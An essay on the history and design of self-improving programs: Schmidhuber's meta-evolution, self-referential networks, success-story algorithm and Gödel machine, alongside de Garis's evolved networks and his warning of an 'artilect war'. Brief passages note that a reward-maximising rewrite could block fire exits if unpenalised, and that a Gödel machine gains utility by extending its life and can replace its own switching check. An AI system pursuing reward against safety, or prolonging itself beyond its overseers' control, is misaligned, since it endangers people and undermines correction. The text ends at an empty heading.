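# Schmidhuber's Gödel machines and de Garis's artilect war: two European accounts of self-improving machines

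## Who Schmidhuber and de Garis are, and the ideas they started from

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself, including the part that makes the improvements. A chess program that tunes its opening moves gets better at chess, but it improves recursively only if it also gets better at tuning. In the late 1980s two researchers in Europe, working separately, asked what happens when a machine can improve the thing that makes it intelligent. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, treated this as a problem in mathematics and engineering. In 2003 he designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Hugo de Garis, an Australian who trained in Brussels, saw a political problem. He argued from 1989 that people could not control machines that modify themselves, and he came to believe that the quarrel over building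 them would end in a war that kills billions.

The idea of a self-improving machine is older than either man's work. The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, set it out in a 1965 paper on the "first ultraintelligent machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the core of his argument. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

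Good's argument is very short for such a large conclusion, and it leaves open how a machine would find a better design and how it would know that it had found one. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, calls Good's remarks informal and speculative, points out that Good had no concrete algorithm, and describes his own 1987 thesis as making "aspects of" them concrete. In a lecture for a general audience, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, he also links the Gödel machine to Good, saying that his machines formalise Good's remarks "in a certain sense". Both qualifications are fair, because a precise description of a program that improves itself is not evidence that its improvements would snowball.

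De Garis's debt to Good is harder to trace. The subtitle of his first philosophical essay on the subject contains the words "ultra intelligent machine", although its reference list doesn't include Good. But the reasoning is recognisably the same as Good's. The smarter the machine, the better and faster it redesigns itself, until it reaches a take-off point beyond which people are to it as mice are to people.

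### Jürgen Schmidhuber

Schmidhuber was born in Munich in 1963 and studied at the Technical University there. His diploma thesis, the German counterpart of a master's thesis, was about programs that learn how to learn, and he drew a robot bootstrapping itself for the cover. Munich remained his main base until 1995, when he moved to Switzerland to help direct IDSIA.

IDSIA, the Istituto Dalle Molle di Studi sull'Intelligenza Artificiale, is an AI research institute near Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland. A foundation of the Italian businessman Angelo Dalle Molle set it up in 1988, and the Università della Svizzera italiana and the university of applied sciences SUPSI now run it together. Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine there, but most people in machine learning know him instead for long short-term memory, a neural network design that can retain information over long sequences.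 He published it with his former student Sepp Hochreiter in 1997, and speech recognition and translation systems used it widely in the 2010s.

Since 2021 Schmidhuber has also worked at KAUST, the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. On 24 September 2026 the Tokyo company Sakana AI made him its Chief Scientific Advisor, a post he holds in addition to his other two. According to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), he will travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide a new laboratory for recursive self-improvement. The company credits his 1987 thesis with shaping several of its systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which changes its own code and keeps changes based on test scores.

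The same announcement describes him as the universally recognised "father of modern AI". This is praise from a new employer, and the title is not universally accepted. Schmidhuber has spent years in public disputes with other prominent researchers over who invented what, and his historical notes, including the 2026 one, are partly arguments for his side. Anyone can check what he published and when, but his claims to have been first need more care because they depend on what counts as the same idea.

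### Hugo de Garis

De Garis trained and worked in Europe but was born in Sydney in 1947. This account of his life comes from the autobiographical chapter of *The Artilect War* (2001), his book-length manuscript. He took degrees in applied mathematics and theoretical physics. Australia conscripted him for the Vietnam War, but he found an antiwar psychiatrist who diagnosed a severe personality disorder after talking to him for two minutes, and he failed the army medical. Soon afterwards he took a boat to England. He tutored Cambridge undergraduates in mathematics, moved to Brussels to work in the computer industry, got bored, and at 40 decided to return to university for a doctorate in AI.

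De Garis received his PhD from the Université Libre de Bruxelles (ULB). The degree is usually dated to 1992, but a biography that the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University posted for one of his talks, around 1999, gives 1991. Early in 1992 he left for a fellowship in Tsukuba, Japan, and in 1993 he joined ATR, a telecommunications research institute near Kyoto. By then he had lived in England and Belgium for about twenty years.

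At ATR, de Garis announced that he would build an artificial brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most researchers at the time were using networks of tens to hundreds of neurons, and he says that people laughed at him. By January 1999 the plan was more modest. *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (Bashor, 1999) reported that 40 million neurons, in up to 32,000 modules, would control a robot kitten, and that de Garis would count the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour. The special computer for the project reached Kyoto that year with bugs in it, and real experiments could not start until mid-2000. In 2001 de Garis put the size of his network at nearly 100 million neurons, about a tenth of the original goal, though a neuron count shows very little about what a network can do.

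Felix Gers, a young German who was one of de Garis's few collaborators in Kyoto, spent 1996 at ATR. He devised the simplified neural model that made it possible to implement de Garis's networks in electronics. He then left for a doctorate in Switzerland, where he worked with Schmidhuber at IDSIA on long short-term memory.

De Garis returned to Brussels in 2000 to join Starlab, a private research laboratory that went bankrupt the next year. He taught at Utah State University from 2001 to 2006 and then at two Chinese universities, Wuhan and Xiamen. A grant of 3 million yuan (about $436,000) in 2008 paid for another artificial brain. A conference paper he wrote that year, also called *The Artilect War*, lists him as director of the "China-Brain Project". He retired in late 2010.

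De Garis spent most of his career trying to build early versions of the machines he was warning about, and he says openly that he felt torn. He was also an experienced publicist. In the 1980s he campaigned in the European media for what he called masculism, a men's counterpart to feminism. By his own count he made more than 150 media appearances, and he writes that the campaign taught him how to push a new ideology to the press. None of this makes his argument wrong, but the amount of coverage he attracted is poor evidence that other researchers agreed with him.

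It is unclear where de Garis was when he first made the argument, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay in the *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*. ("Artilect", from "artificial intellect", is his word for a machine far more intelligent than people.) Copies on the web give May 1989 as the date of writing and ATR in Kyoto as his address, but he did not reach Japan until 1992 or ATR until 1993. The copies come from the homepage he kept at ATR, and one has a print date of 20 March 1999, so he probably added his address at the time to an old text.

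In May 1989 de Garis was living in Brussels and was most probably already a doctoral student at ULB, where he dates the start of his research to about 1989. *Genetic programming artificial nervous systems artificial embryos and embryological electronics* (1991), a paper he gave in Dortmund in October 1990, lists two addresses, ULB's CADEPS unit for artificial intelligence and artificial life and a centre at George Mason University. The warning came several years before the artificial-brain project. A companion article of June 1989, *What If AI Succeeds?*, asks whether people or artilects should be the dominant species and calls for a world conference on the question. Its forecast starts from the growth of computing capacity, while his own networks at ULB never had more than 16 neurons.

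### The concepts they worked with

Schmidhuber and de Garis found different ways to fill the gap that Good left. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine relies on proof to tell whether a change is an improvement. De Garis's networks, and the self-modifying artilects he feared, rely on trying changes and keeping the ones that work.

A program is a list of instructions, and data is what the instructions work on. In a program that doubles numbers, "multiply by 2" is the instruction and a 7 that a user types in is data. A computer stores both as numbers in the same memory, so a second program can take the first as its data and change the 2 to a 3, which makes it a program that triples. A program can also change its own code this way. Self-modification in this sense is easy, but nearly all random edits make a program worse or break it, so the hard part is telling which edits help.

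"Help" needs a measure. In the branch of machine learning that both the Gödel machine and much of Schmidhuber's earlier work belong to, the measure starts from reward, a number that the system receives as it acts. A delivery robot might gain 1 point for each parcel it delivers and lose 10 for each collision. A utility function is the formula that turns such numbers into a single score for how well the machine is doing, and usually that score is the total reward it can expect from now on:

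u = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward at the next step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Suppose the robot can take a slow route, on which it will certainly deliver 10 parcels, or a fast one, on which it will deliver 14 but has an even chance of one collision. The slow route scores 10 and the fast one 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9, so the slow route is better. If the chance of a collision drops to one in five, the fast route scores 12 and is better. A change to the robot's code can be judged the same way, by comparing the expected total under the new code with the expected total under the old. This comparison includes only what the rewards measure, so a rewrite that makes the robot block fire exits can still count as an improvement if nobody deducts points for that.

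Proving that a rewrite raises that total is different from estimating the total. A proof is a chain of statements, each of which either is an axiom (a statement accepted as a starting point) or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, if S(x) is the number after x, two axioms about addition are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Since 1 is S(0), the second axiom turns 1 + 1 into S(1 + 0). The first axiom turns 1 + 0 into 1, which leaves S(1), or 2, and so proves that 1 + 1 = 2. A computer can check every step of this without understanding numbers. It can also search for proofs by generating chains until one ends in the statement it needs. Schmidhuber wrote axioms about the machine itself (its hardware, its starting program and its utility function) so that a computer might prove that a rewrite is useful.

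The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that this method has limits. To do so, he turned formulas into numbers, a trick that also inspired the Gödel machine. In one textbook version of the code, the sign 0 gets the number 6 and the sign = gets 5. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes 2⁶ × 3⁵ × 5⁶, or 243,000,000. Because a whole number splits into primes in only one way, anyone can work back from the number to the formula. Gödel numbered proofs in the same way. A system of axioms about arithmetic can therefore express facts about formulas and proofs, including its own.

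Gödel used this to build a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system contains no proof of G. If the system proves only true statements, it cannot prove G, because a proof of G would make G false. G therefore has no proof, which makes it true. Adding G as an axiom produces a larger system with an unprovable truth of its own. The result, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, holds for every consistent system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber accepts that the theorem also limits his machines. Some rewrites may be useful even though the machine can never prove that they are.

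A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection and needs no proof. It makes many candidate solutions, scores each one, discards the worst, and breeds the next batch from the best. For example, in his doctoral work de Garis wanted a network of 16 artificial neurons to make a pair of stick legs walk on a computer screen. Every neuron sent signals to every neuron, itself included, which made 256 connections. He wrote the strength of each connection as 8 binary digits, so a row of 2,048 zeros and ones described a whole network. De Garis explains that one starts with, say, 100 random rows, builds the network that each row describes, and measures how far its legs walk in a fixed time. The rows that produce the longest walks are kept and copied. Some copies undergo mutation, in which a 0 flips to a 1 or the reverse. Others undergo crossover, in which two parents swap their tails, so that 110010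 and 001111, cut in the middle, yield 110111 and 001010. Most of these changes do harm. De Garis told Bashor that perhaps one in a hundred mutants would beat its parent, but that is enough over hundreds of generations.

De Garis went on from stick legs to a simulated lizard with an artificial nervous system that could recognise and react to prey, predators and mates. In another experiment, which Damerow describes in *Genetic Programming*, de Garis evolved rules that made a cluster of cells grow into a chosen shape. The target was a triangle, and the best result overlapped it by 93 per cent.

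The method works even if nobody understands the winning network. The abstract of the 1991 paper presents this as the attraction, because evolution can produce systems whose inner dynamics are probably too complicated to analyse. The drawback is that the score covers only what somebody measured. A network that walks well on a flat screen is not guaranteed to walk well on a slope, whereas a proof holds in every case that its axioms correctly describe. In his essay of May 1989, de Garis had already treated the same opacity as a reason for alarm when a machine experiments on itself. Schmidhuber had also begun with evolution. His 1987 thesis applied a method for breeding programs to itself, so that the programs competing to survive were themselves methods for breeding programs.

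## Programs that changed their own learning rules, 1987 to 1997

De Garis evolved his networks with a method that could not change itself. If mutation flipped too many digits, he had to lower the rate himself. Schmidhuber wanted machines that could also learn their learning method. Over ten years he tried this with genetic programming, with neural networks and finally with the success-story algorithm, which undoes a learner's changes to itself when they stop improving its performance. Only this last method was seriously tested at the time.

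### The 1987 thesis

In the abstract of his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning* (1987), Schmidhuber argues that no small set of algorithms can capture learning. He concludes that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving its strategies for solving it.

Genetic programming is a genetic algorithm whose candidates are programs. If the task is to sort lists, the first population consists of sorting programs, each scored on how well it sorts. Normally a person writes the procedure that turns good sorting programs into new ones. In Schmidhuber's scheme, which he called meta-evolution, that procedure is itself a program in a second population, and it scores well if the sorting programs it produces sort well. A third population contains programs that produce new programs for the second, and so on.

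The computation required rises quickly with each level. If it takes 100 sorting programs to judge one breeder, and 100 breeders to judge one breeder of breeders, a single score on the third level requires 10,000 sorting programs, and one on the fourth requires a million. A fixed method also has to run the top population, however many levels there are.

The thesis also introduced reinforcement learners called PSALMs, short for "prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms". A PSALM consists of agents that bid for the right to act, and the winners may receive reward from outside when they reach a goal. Agents can also build new agents, alter existing ones or transfer credit to each other, so the system can learn how to share out credit as well as how to act. The American computer scientist John Holland had already designed a learning system in which rules bid against each other,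 but it could create credit out of nothing and cause inflation. Schmidhuber added a conservation law that prevents agents from doing this.

To try out the idea, Schmidhuber implemented a simple language that could refer to and extend itself, and put it under pressure to organise itself. He says in the abstract that the results show no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were clearly too weak to make one likely. He offers the work more as inspiration than as practical guidance.

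Schmidhuber later described the thesis more boldly. In the technical note of September 2026, he writes that it contained "the first concrete RSI algorithms" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He had made nearly the same claim in slides (Schmidhuber, 2017). The earlier work he cites makes his claim less clear-cut.

The abstract of Schmidhuber's thesis names EURISKO, a program by the American researcher Douglas Lenat, as a source of ideas. EURISKO discovered rules of thumb, and some of its rules applied to its own rules. Ralph Kenyon reproduces a passage by Richard Forsyth in which EURISKO found that rules written by people tended to be better than its own, produced a rule to delete all machine-made rules, and deleted that rule first. Lenat had published on this line of work by 1983, so a running program was editing its own rules at least four years before the thesis.

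Schmidhuber answers that EURISKO depended on people. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), his main paper on the Gödel machine, he calls Lenat's learner "human-assisted" and "non-autonomous". He also describes his meta-evolution as an extension of Nichael Cramer's genetic programming, and his learning economies as an extension of Holland's. So he has a reasonable claim to an early design for self-improvement on any number of levels without human direction. If "concrete" means a program that demonstrably changed its own rules, EURISKO has the better claim, because his thesis did not demonstrate this.

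### A neural network that rewrites its own weights

A neural network's behaviour depends on the strengths of its connections, called weights. Training usually changes the weights by a rule that a programmer has chosen, and the network can access neither the rule nor the weights. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (Schmidhuber, 1993) describes a network that can read and change all of its weights while it runs. Schmidhuber first wrote about such networks in a technical report of November 1992.

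The trick is to give every connection an address in binary. For 1,000 connections ten digits are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten of the network's units spell out the address of a weight to read, and the value of that weight arrives at a special input one step later. Another ten units spell out the address of a weight to change, and one more unit gives the amount of the change, Δ:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) × g(‖adr(w) − mod(t)‖²)

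Here w is a weight, adr(w) is its address and mod(t) is the address the network has just output. The function g is close to 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 when they don't. If the network outputs 0000000101 with Δ at −0.2, the weight at that address falls from, say, 0.7 to 0.5 and the others don't change. The network also receives the size of its latest errors as input. The connections to the address units have addresses too, so the network can also change how it makes later changes.

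At first the weights are random, and so are the changes the network makes to them. The changes become useful through training by gradient descent, the standard method of nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In this design, gradient descent adjusts only the starting weights. The network works through a sequence of examples, changing its own weights as it goes, and the training procedure adds up its errors. The procedure then discards the changed weights, nudges the starting weights in a direction that should reduce the total error, and begins again. This favours starting weights that lead the network to change itself in helpful ways.

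"There is no way of making everything adaptive," Schmidhuber writes, because the system must always favour algorithms that lead to good evaluations and must not be able to change that rule. The addressing equations are also fixed.

Schmidhuber lists the design's practical drawbacks. The work per time step grows with n² log n, where n is the number of connections. A network with 1,000 connections needs on the order of 10 million operations per step, and doubling its connections more than quadruples the work. He also expects many local minima, where training gets stuck because every small change makes the result worse. In a companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (1993), he calls the design a thought experiment and leaves the tests for later.

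In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), including Schmidhuber, write that there had been "few if any practical studies" of self-modifying networks since the 1990s. They replaced the binary addresses with an update that needs less computation and changes many weights at once. They compared the result with DeltaNet, in which one network with fixed weights writes the weights of another.

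In one test, each network was given five photographs from each of five unfamiliar categories and then had to classify a new photograph. The self-modifying network was right 61.4 per cent of the time and DeltaNet 62.7 per cent. In another test, the images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs. After the switch, the self-modifying network scored 53.3 per cent and DeltaNet 50.4 per cent. A network that can change how it adapts should have an advantage when the task changes, and this one had a small one.

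### How the success-story algorithm works

The 1993 network learns by going through sequences repeatedly from fresh starts. A robot at work cannot start over to check whether it would have done better without its last change, and it receives no reward during the time it spends learning. Schmidhuber addressed this problem in a 1994 report, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*.

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, define a learner's policy as all of its modifiable components. A self-modifying policy is one that includes the learning algorithm, so it can change the way it changes itself. Most such changes will be bad, and the success-story algorithm is there to remove them. Before each change, the learner saves the old version of whatever it is about to alter. At checkpoints, the algorithm works out the average reward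 per time step since each surviving change, and requires these averages to rise from the oldest change to the newest:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the checkpoints after which the surviving changes began. If the newest change breaks the ordering, the algorithm restores the saved version and tests the next newest change, repeating this until the ordering holds.

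Suppose a learner reaches a checkpoint every 100 steps, and makes change A after the first checkpoint and change B after the second.

| Time | Total reward | Rate since birth | Rate since A | Rate since B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | | | Learner makes A |
| 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | | A stays, learner makes B |
| 300 | 42 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | B goes, A stays |

At time 300 the learner has earned 12 points in the 100 steps since B, a rate of 0.12. It has earned 32 points in the 200 steps since A, a rate of 0.16. The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, which breaks the ordering, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A because the rate since A is still higher than the learner's average since it started, 0.14.

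If the learner had earned nothing after B, the reward rate since A and the rate since birth would both have been 0.10. The algorithm would then have undone A as well, although A had doubled the reward rate before B. The algorithm has only one history to work from, and it evaluates each change together with everything that followed. This is deliberate, because an early change may matter mainly for the later changes it makes possible, but it also means that a good change can be undone because a later one was bad.

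### The experiments of 1997

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) ran the main tests in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They began with a maze of 952 open squares in which the agent could sense only whether the way was clear ahead, to the left or to the right. Universal search, a systematic way of trying out programs, found the shortest route after 97 million steps. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also had limited information and failed to solve the maze within a billion steps. The maze suited program search because four instructions could describe the 127-step route, and this test did not use the success-story algorithm.

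In the second experiment, the agent had to find four goals in a smaller maze, then five, six and seven. The learner was a version of universal search that made instructions more likely once they had been part of a solution. The researchers tested it with and without the success-story algorithm's undoing, and tuned the learning rate separately for each version. Over the whole run, the learner needed 873,000 steps with undoing and 1.82 million without it. It solved every task at every learning rate they tried when it used undoing, but worked only at low rates otherwise.

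Undoing changes helped most when the sixth goal was added. The learner was too strongly biased toward its solution for the fifth goal and was earning new reward too slowly, so the algorithm undid some of the recent changes. The learner then found all six goals in 85,000 steps, compared with 192,000 without undoing. Most of the improvement over plain search still came from learning. When first given the seven-goal task, plain search took 27.8 million steps, the learner without undoing took 289,000, and the learner with undoing took 230,000.

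Unlike the learners in the two mazes, the learner in the third experiment could change its own learning rule. It drew each instruction at random according to a table of probabilities, which was its policy. Most instructions did arithmetic or moved numbers around, but one raised a chosen probability in the table by 15 per cent, and so could make itself more or less likely to be drawn in future. The task was to compute x + y, then x + y − z, and then the second, fourth and eighth powers of x + y − z, with a reward for each correct answer.

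After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the eighth power almost perfectly, using two subtractions and three squarings. It had made about half a million changes to itself, of which about 200 survived. It changed itself much more often soon after the start than later, when little remained to learn.

Schmidhuber and colleagues compared their learner with a weak baseline. They calculated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials for the eighth power, which makes their learner a billion times faster. But random search would have to find the answer in one go, while their learner worked up to it through easier functions. They did not run a learner with a fixed learning rule on the same sequence of functions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-modification.

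The paper also summarises two experiments with several learners. In one, two agents had to fetch keys and open doors for each other before either could reach a goal. Their average time to finish fell by a factor of 60. Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the same task. In the other experiment, three agents chased each other, and each gradually reduced its losses even though its opponents were also improving.

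### What measuring past reward leaves out

When a new task arrives, reward usually drops. The reward rate measured since the latest changes drops furthest, so the algorithm starts undoing those changes whether or not they caused the drop. This happened in an unsigned toy reimplementation, cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*. Its strict version of the rule discarded nearly everything at each switch of task, until the programmer gave every change a minimum trial period. With that fix, the learner solved 83 per cent of its final attempts, compared with 70 per cent without any undoing and 100 per cent when it started afresh on each task. The mazes were tiny and the learner was much simpler than the 1997 one, so this is only a hint, but it does show that keeping what worked before can be worse than forgetting it.

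Schmidhuber and colleagues only assume that a change that has survived so far will remain useful until the next checkpoint. They cannot say in general how fast the learner will improve or whether it will ever find the policy that earns the most, and a learner that never changes itself also satisfies the rule.

The algorithm also doesn't compare a change with the alternatives. In the example above, A survived because the learner earned more after it than before. Some other change might have earned twice as much, but the learner would have had to try it to find out. The undoing rule is outside the policy, so the learner can influence when the next checkpoint comes but can't replace the rule with a better one. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) says he turned to proof in the Gödel machine because there was no guarantee that the self-improvements were optimal.

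## How a Gödel machine is built and when it rewrites itself

Schmidhuber first posted the design of the Gödel machine in September 2003 and was on a fifth version by December 2006. A Gödel machine makes a change only after proving that the change is worthwhile, whereas the success-story algorithm undid changes that had not helped. The program that searches for proofs is part of the software that the machine can rewrite.

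### The starting program

In the Serious Science lecture, Schmidhuber explains that any traditional computer becomes a Gödel machine when somebody loads the right program, and that it can compute only what other computers can. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), he adds that the hardware could even be a neural network, with a starting pattern of activity in place of a program.

The machine has a single life of T steps. At step t its storage holds a string of zeros and ones, s(t), and the world around it is in some state, Env(t). The hardware applies a fixed rule, F, to get from one step to the next:

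s(t) = F(s(t−1), Env(t−1))

The machine's storage includes a clock (*time*), which the hardware advances by one at each step. It also holds the latest input from the world (*x*), the machine's output (*y*), such as a signal to a robot's motors, and the software (*p*).

At step 1, *p* contains two programs. One is a problem solver that acts in the world. It can be any existing method, such as Q-learning, and doesn't have to be good. The other is the proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of *p*, including rewrites of itself.

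The two programs run side by side, and a third component divides the computer's time between them. Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group who was building a Gödel machine in 2013, called this component the scheduler in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. The searcher can read and rewrite the scheduler too.

### What the machine tries to maximise

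Schmidhuber's usual utility function is expected future reward, written here for a machine in a particular state:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here r(time) is the reward at the current step and r(T) the reward at the last. The bar means "given", so the formula gives the expected total reward when the storage is in state s and the world in state Env. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ, which may be unknown except that it belongs to a set M of possible distributions.

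The formula leaves out past rewards because no rewrite can alter them. A machine that spends a million steps on a calculation has a million fewer steps in which to collect rewards, so a rewrite that only speeds up the machine can raise u. The machine can also raise u by extending its life.

Many familiar problems fit this form. To make the machine search for a short round trip through a set of cities, Schmidhuber gives it one reward at step T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route found so far. To make it settle an open question in mathematics quickly, he gives it a reward of 1/t for the first proof or disproof, where t is the time it took. A third example is a robot that burns at least a litre of petrol an hour, must find hidden fuel depots, and earns reward in proportion to how long it survives. The designer can also choose a different formula, such as one that scores the worst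 case instead of the average.

### The axioms

The axioms from which the machine builds its proofs are part of *p*, and Schmidhuber sorts them into six kinds.

| Kind of axiom | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each step changes the storage | Unless bit 65 signals a jump, the address of the next instruction goes up by 1 |
| Reward | What earns reward and what costs it | Whenever input bits 17 and 18 are both 1, the total reward rises by 3 |
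| Environment | How the world can respond to outputs | The current input always reveals the full state of the world, as the grid does in noughts and crosses |
| Uncertainty and string handling | Probability, arithmetic and operations on bits | The probabilities of an event and of its opposite add up to 1 |
| Initial state | The contents of the storage at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at step 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

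The hardware and initial-state axioms together let the machine reason about its own behaviour. It can deduce what its storage will contain after the next step from the current contents and the effect of the next instruction. It can repeat this deduction to work out what any program it runs will do, including the proof searcher, as long as the inputs are known.

Usually they aren't known, so a proof has to use probabilities. In Schmidhuber's sample theorem, if certain bits of the storage and the input have certain values now, then at some point within 15,597 steps a particular input will have a probability above 99.8 per cent. The theorem holds for every distribution in M, so the proof doesn't depend on which one is true. Machine learning researchers routinely prove theorems about expected rewards in uncertain worlds. To those who doubt that proof is useful in such worlds, Schmidhuber replies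 that a machine with the same axioms can prove such theorems too.

The environment axioms are the hardest to supply. An engineer can look up how a processor works, but nobody has a complete list of rules for a kitchen or a stock market. Schmidhuber allows these axioms to be very weak, for example stating only that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs. Weak axioms are more likely to be true, but fewer useful theorems follow from them.

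### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe *p* and are also part of *p*, which looks circular. An axiom such as "bit 7 was 0 at step 1" takes up many bits, so a list with one axiom for each bit of *p* would be far longer than the program that has to contain it.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove that no finite string can contain an exact copy of itself as a smaller part, because the part is shorter than the whole. A program that describes itself without outside help must instead store a description of its working parts and machinery that expands the description into the full text.

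An instruction in English can do the same:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole instruction, including its quotation marks. The words before the quotation are a command that uses the quoted words as data. It uses them twice, once to produce the command and once to produce the data, so the instruction doesn't have to contain a complete copy of itself.

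Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computation someone wants a program to carry out on its own text, some program exists that does it. Schmidhuber addresses the apparent circularity by observing that "some software may include a program that can print the software". The axioms therefore need only a recipe for reconstructing the storage at step 1, which the searcher can use to find any bit it needs.

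### Why a proof cannot contain a false step

The searcher writes and runs short programs, called proof techniques, that produce the proofs. A short program can produce a very long proof, for example by applying the same rule a million times, so searching this way can be much faster than going through all proofs in order of length.

A proof technique can read the whole storage, but it can write freely only on a scratch area. A second area holds the proof so far, as a list of theorems, and a third holds the switchprog, the candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. Before each new technique starts, the machine wipes the scratch area and the proof.

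Six special instructions connect the technique to the proof and the switchprog:

- *get-axiom(n)* adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the kth rule of inference to lines m and n, and adds the result.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes line m to free storage.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits m to n of the scratch area into the switchprog.
- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits m to n of the storage and adds their value to the proof, labelled with the time.
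- *check()* tests whether the last line of the proof justifies a rewrite and, if it does, starts the rewrite.

A three-line proof shows how these instructions work together. The technique first calls *get-axiom* to add the reward axiom from the table, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever bits 17 and 18 are both 1. It then calls *state2theorem(17, 18)*, which adds the observation that both bits were 1 at step 5,000. Finally, it calls *apply-rule*, which combines these two lines to derive the third, that the total reward rose by 3 at step 5,000.

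A faulty technique cannot simply write that the reward rose by 300, because it has no instruction for writing a line of its own choice. *Get-axiom* adds only axioms. *Apply-rule* adds only what follows from earlier lines, and if the rule doesn't fit those lines, the machine stops the technique. *State2theorem* adds only what is actually in the storage. *Set-switchprog* and *check* add nothing to the proof. *Delete-theorem* can remove a line that later lines depended on, but those lines followed from it when *apply-rule* added them, and they remain true without it. (*Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber's shorter version from 2005, has only the other five instructions.) The machine therefore never has to check a finished proof for mistakes.

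This guarantee covers the proof steps but not the axioms. If somebody writes an axiom that gives the machine 3 points for an input that actually signals damage, the machine will validly derive false conclusions from it. The guarantee also assumes perfect hardware. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and that a realistic machine would have to treat its theorems as true only with a certain probability.

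*State2theorem* needs more care than the others, because the machine is reading its own storage while it runs. The address of the next instruction, for example, changes many times while the machine is reading it. *State2theorem* therefore first tests whether the bits would change during the reading. If they would, it adds nothing; otherwise it adds a line with a time label. In Schmidhuber's example, a technique calls *state2theorem(6, 9)* at step 7,770,000, and the new line records that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The test and reading the clock took the 5,555 steps in between. With this line, the machine doesn't have to derive the value of those bits from everything that has happened since step 1.

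Steunebrink ran into the same difficulty when he built Sleight, a programming system meant to run a Gödel machine. He told Muehlhauser that automated reasoning methods usually assume the facts don't change during the reasoning, which is false when those facts include the reasoner's own changing state. By default, Sleight pauses a process while the machine inspects it. It divides the work into blocks so small that a desktop computer of the time could pause for inspection at about 50 million points per second.

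### From a finished proof to a rewrite

The searcher is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit in the storage that starts at 0, and 1 means that the machine will run the switchprog. The sign ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown", so the two sides describe the same machine in the same world at step t₁, except for that bit. The machine runs the switchprog on the left side and continues with *p* unchanged on the right. The theorem is that rewriting at step t₁ leads to more expected reward than not rewriting.

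Continuing to run *p* includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side accounts for every better switchprog that the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber therefore claims that each rewrite is globally optimal.

The machine doesn't need to work out either side of the inequality exactly. In Schmidhuber's example, a switchprog would double the speed of one routine in the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the few steps it takes, even without an estimate of the machine's lifetime reward. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version of the theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it can prove that the rewrite does no harm.

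The theorem must be about a future step, t₁, because checking the proof and switching take time. The machine's storage changes in the meantime, so a theorem about the moment when the proof was finished would be out of date.

When a technique calls *check()*, *check()* first tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of a target theorem. If it does, a small built-in routine calculates whether there is enough time to set the switchbit before t₁. If there isn't, *check()* ends without changing anything, and the searcher needs a new proof with a later t₁. If there is, *check()* sets the switchbit to 1, reads the clock repeatedly until t₁ has passed, and transfers control of the computer to the switchprog.

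No other instruction can set the switchbit or start the switchprog, so at first every rewrite has to go through this procedure. The switchprog determines what happens afterwards. It might make a small change, set the switchbit back to 0 and return control to *p*, after which the search for the next rewrite continues. It might also replace the whole procedure.

### A worked example: the lever

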